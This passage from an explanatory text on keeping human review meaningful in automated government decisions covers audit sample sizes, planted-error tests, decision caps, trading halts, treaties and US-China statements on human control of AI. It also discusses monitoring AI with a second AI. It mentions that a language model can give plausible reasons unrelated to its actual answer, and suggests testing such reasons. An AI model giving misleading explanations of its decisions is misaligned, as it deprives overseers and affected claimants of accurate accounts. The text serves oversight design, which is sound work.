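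A second AI is more useful if it comes from another supplier, searches records that the first one didn't have, or has instructions to make the best case against the draft. The official could also write down her own view of some cases before she sees the machine's answer. An agency can test how well these methods work by planting files with known errors among the real ones and measuring what share of the errors reviewers catch. Nobody could calculate that share for Michigan's fraud cases. Airport software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of ordinary luggage, which keeps screeners alert and measures what they miss. But planting files takes up reviewers' time and can embarrass the agency, so managers under pressure may make the tests easier or stop them.

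### What a random audit can find

Under random audit, most cases get no human review at all. A fairly small sample can still reveal a lot about the whole. If 1 percent of decisions are wrong, one randomly chosen case is correct with probability 0.99, and n such cases are all correct with probability 0.99ⁿ. To be 95 percent sure of meeting at least one error, an auditor must bring that probability down to 0.05:

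0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

She therefore needs 299 cases. The total number of decisions doesn't appear in the formula, so 299 is enough whether the office makes 30,000 decisions or 30 million. An office with only a few hundred cases would need somewhat fewer.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Cases needed to be 95% sure of meeting an error | Time at 12 minutes a case |
|---|---|---|
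| 10% | 29 | 6 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 12 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 60 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 599 hours |

The agency can't tell from a single error how common errors are. To measure an error rate of about 1 percent to within half a percentage point, it needs to check roughly 1,500 cases. The table's figures also hold only if the auditor recognises every mistake. If she catches only 40 percent of them, just 0.4 percent of the cases will look wrong to her, and she needs to check 748 cases instead of 299 to have the same chance of spotting one.

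An error that affects a small group is harder to find. Suppose software wrongly decides 10 percent of the cases that involve foreign documents, and these make up 2 percent of all cases. The error then affects 0.2 percent of all decisions, so a general sample would need 1,497 cases for a 95 percent chance of including at least one. A separate sample of 29 cases with foreign documents would do as well, but the agency must first think to check that group. At the least, an agency should sample refusals separately from approvals.

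Random audits protect the system much better than they protect individual claimants. If the software decides 30,000 cases a day and gets 1 percent wrong, it makes 300 wrong decisions daily. An auditor who examines 299 cases, about 1 percent of the total, finds about three of those errors, and the other 297 stand. Repairing the fault next month would help later claimants, but not someone wrongly refused the money she needs for this month's rent.

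A duty to trace each error to its cause and reopen similar cases would help her. This is feasible when the fault has a recognisable pattern, as with Robodebt's averaged incomes, but much harder if a language model occasionally misreads a letter for no apparent reason.

Agencies can weaken an audit without abolishing it by shrinking the sample, showing auditors the machine's answer first, or recording mistakes as differences of opinion. Sampling also keeps at least a few officials practiced at reviewing cases, which may help to defend it.

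### Slowing decisions down on purpose

An agency can wait a week before putting a decision into effect, even if software reached it in two minutes. The city could post the café owner's drawing online for seven days, giving the wheelchair user time to point out the bus stop. A benefits agency could keep paying a claimant until she has had time to object. American law already has a similar rule. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it cuts off welfare payments.

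A minimum waiting time suits decisions that take something away or that affect neighbours. It does little for a person whose first claim is refused, since she has no existing payments that could continue during the wait, and it hurts someone waiting for approval. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the time to look at the case.

A daily cap on decisions per official directly targets rubber-stamping. In the licensing office, a reviewer with six hours a day and twelve minutes a case would have a limit of 30 cases a day. When too many cases arrive, the public sees a growing backlog instead of officials rushing their approvals.

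American medical laboratories have worked under such a cap for decades. In the 1980s newspapers reported that some laboratories were rushing technicians through Pap smears, which screen for cervical cancer, and that the technicians were missing cancers. Under rules that followed a 1988 law, a technician may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours. Before reporting negative results, which nobody would complain about, the laboratory must also have a qualified person re-examine at least a tenth of them.

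Machines later began to show technicians which parts of a slide to look at, and regulators let a slide examined only at those points count as half, so a technician could clear twice as many. That may well be justified if the machines are good. It also shows how a change in counting can loosen a cap even though the limit is still 100.

Stock exchanges stop all trading when prices fall too fast. American exchanges adopted market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the present rules, a fall of 7 percent in the S&P 500 share index normally stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. Trading stopped this way four times in March 2020. Nobody examines individual trades during a halt, but people get time to find out what is happening.

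An agency could set a similar trigger for refusals. If software normally refuses 10 percent of 30,000 daily cases, chance alone will rarely move the daily total more than about 100 away from 3,000. A day with 3,300 refusals would almost certainly mean that the applications or the software had changed. Robodebt's sudden jump in volume would have set off any sensible trigger. This kind of trigger would miss a fault present from the first day, because the normal figure would already include it.

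The hardest part of a halt is restarting. If the office halts all automated decisions for one day, it has 30,000 cases to clear, which would take its 100 reviewers ten days, and managers will want the software back before they understand the fault. If it halts only refusals, the reviewers can decide almost all of that day's refusals themselves. The office also has to set the trigger for a halt carefully. China introduced market-wide halts in stock trading in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after they had closed the market early twice in four days. Critics thought that investors had rushed to sell before the next halt.

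### Agreements between rivals

A government that caps its officials' output may worry about a rival that doesn't, and may want an agreement that binds both. In the earlier model of two competing governments, an agreement to keep sign-off leaves both better off, but a government that secretly breaks it gains 1 a year while the other complies. If the other notices after a year and drops sign-off too, the cheat loses 2 a year from then on. If discovery takes ten years, the cheat gains 1 a year for all ten. The agreement therefore does little unless each side can see whether the other's officials really review cases.

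The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has two relevant treaties. The 2018 update of its data protection convention says, with exceptions, that no one should face a significant, purely automated decision without having their views considered. This gives people a right to be heard but does not require a human to approve the decision. The update needs 38 ratifications to take effect and did not yet have them in early 2025.

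The Council of Europe's convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024. It calls for adequate oversight of AI systems and remedies for people they harm, but doesn't require an official to approve decisions. A Council of Europe leaflet lists 21 signatories, including every G7 member, and one ratification, which the EU completed on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The Council of Europe explains that the convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by its own member states, and the EU isn't a member state. Neither China nor the United Arab Emirates took part in the negotiations. Neither treaty would do much to reassure a government that fears a faster rival.

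The United States and China have reached a much narrower agreement, on nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed this. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the leaders' statement the first of its kind by the two countries and a simple place to start (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons to AI, and he had no assurance that the next administration would keep to the statement.

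Donald Trump and Xi have since gone somewhat further. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Officials could use it to sort out a false alarm like the one over the faulty network scanner. In November, after the two leaders met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. He added that this had nothing to do with competition (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

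No written statement from the talks includes Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in control of military AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese state news agency's account, given in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said more generally that AI should remain under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide what counts as a major operation.

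Governments can agree on human control of nuclear launches more easily than on human approval of benefit claims, mainly because requiring a person to approve launches causes so little delay. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there is no backlog of launches to approve. A mistaken launch would also be a catastrophe for both the United States and China, whereas a wrongly refused benefit in Ohio does China no harm. Finally, two leaders can state the nuclear rule in one sentence, but a treaty on administration would have to define proper review for thousands of kinds of decision, many of them made by local councils.

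For the same reasons, the 2024 statement is weak evidence that rivals can restrain themselves. It ruled out something that, as far as Sullivan knew, neither side was about to do. Restraint is harder in ordinary military decisions, where speed may win a battle. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could rely too heavily on the machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions stay with people. The wording of the November agreement would not prevent this, because an officer could satisfy it by approving a target in five seconds.

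### How outsiders could check that review is real

Benefits offices are much easier for outsiders to inspect than launch procedures, which no government will show a rival. An outsider can start with the payroll, because staff numbers and working hours limit the average time officials could have spent on each decision, whatever the agency claims. In the overloaded licensing office, that limit was 72 seconds.

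Caputo suggests random audits to find officials who approve recommendations faster than they could have checked them. Time records for individual cases can prove that a review was too short, but not that a longer one was careful, since an official can leave a file open without reading it.

Caputo would also monitor how often officials override the machine. If the machine is wrong in 1 percent of cases, the reviewer from the break-even example will override it in about 1.4 percent of all cases. She has a one in four chance of never disagreeing in 100 cases, so a short record of perfect agreement means little. Over 1,000 cases, perfect agreement would be almost impossible by chance. But if the agency turned the override rate into a target, officials would start changing correct decisions to meet it. Planted errors are a better test because the inspector already knows the right answer.

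Governments that wanted to bind each other to keep human approval could exchange these figures every year and let inspectors plant the test files, though neither of the Council of Europe's treaties requires this.

### Whether AI could make oversight cheaper

Inspection takes labour too, and Caputo argues that AI could supply much of it. In his history of American administrative law, he writes that agencies since 1887 have become more capable by becoming more complex, until judges and legislators could no longer follow their reasoning. They fell back on checking procedure, which can be slow and laborious. A recent revision of an air quality standard took three years and a 200-page explanation to change one number.

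Caputo thinks AI could break this pattern, because verifying an answer generally takes less work than producing one, and because an agency can reuse an audit across many cases. A second AI could read every decision and flag the ones people should examine. Corrections would also reach further, since fixing the software changes every later decision, while a court that corrects one biased caseworker leaves thousands of others unchanged.

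Courts would encourage this through what Caputo calls deference to audit. An agency would document each AI system in a "Model and System Dossier" that includes whether officials really use their discretion. It would also test and monitor the system and have an independent party verify the results. In return, courts would presume that the technical part of its decisions was reasonable.

In a hypothetical example, a full audit costs $3 million and individual review costs $12 a case at any volume. One audit a year adds $4 a case in an office with 750,000 cases a year and 40 cents in one with 7.5 million. But if the supplier updates the model every month and each update needs a new audit, the annual cost is $36 million, or $48 a case in the smaller office and $4.80 in the larger, so auditing saves money only in the larger office. Caputo accepts that his claim could fail in a similar way, writing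 that the dossier will be just another layer of procedure if audit costs rise in step with the complexity of the models.

It is also doubtful that checking a decision always takes less work than making it. An AI can quickly confirm that a quoted payslip exists and that the sums are right, but somebody may have to go and measure a pavement to confirm that it is wide enough. The AI's explanations may be unreliable too, because a language model can give plausible reasons that had nothing to do with its answer. Caputo suggests testing the stated reasons against the system's behaviour in similar cases. If the model says it refused a claim because of the applicant's savings, an auditor can lower the savings in a copy of the file and see whether the answer changes.

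If courts defer to audits, an individual could be worse off. A woman whom the software wrongly refuses would face a court that presumes the system works, even if its error rate is 1 percent and her case is one of the errors. She could still win by showing a specific flaw, but much of the evidence would be in documents the agency wrote, and the supplier might claim parts of them as trade secrets. Alongside the audits, people would still need a cheap way to have their own cases reviewed on request.

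Auditors also cost money. Caputo relies on units inside agencies, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office and, for the most consequential systems, a central reviewer. He acknowledges that the outside bodies would need more technical staff. An agency that automates because its budget has shrunk is unlikely to pay for auditors voluntarily. A legislature could require it to spend a fixed share of its savings on independent auditors, and set that share before any reviewers leave.
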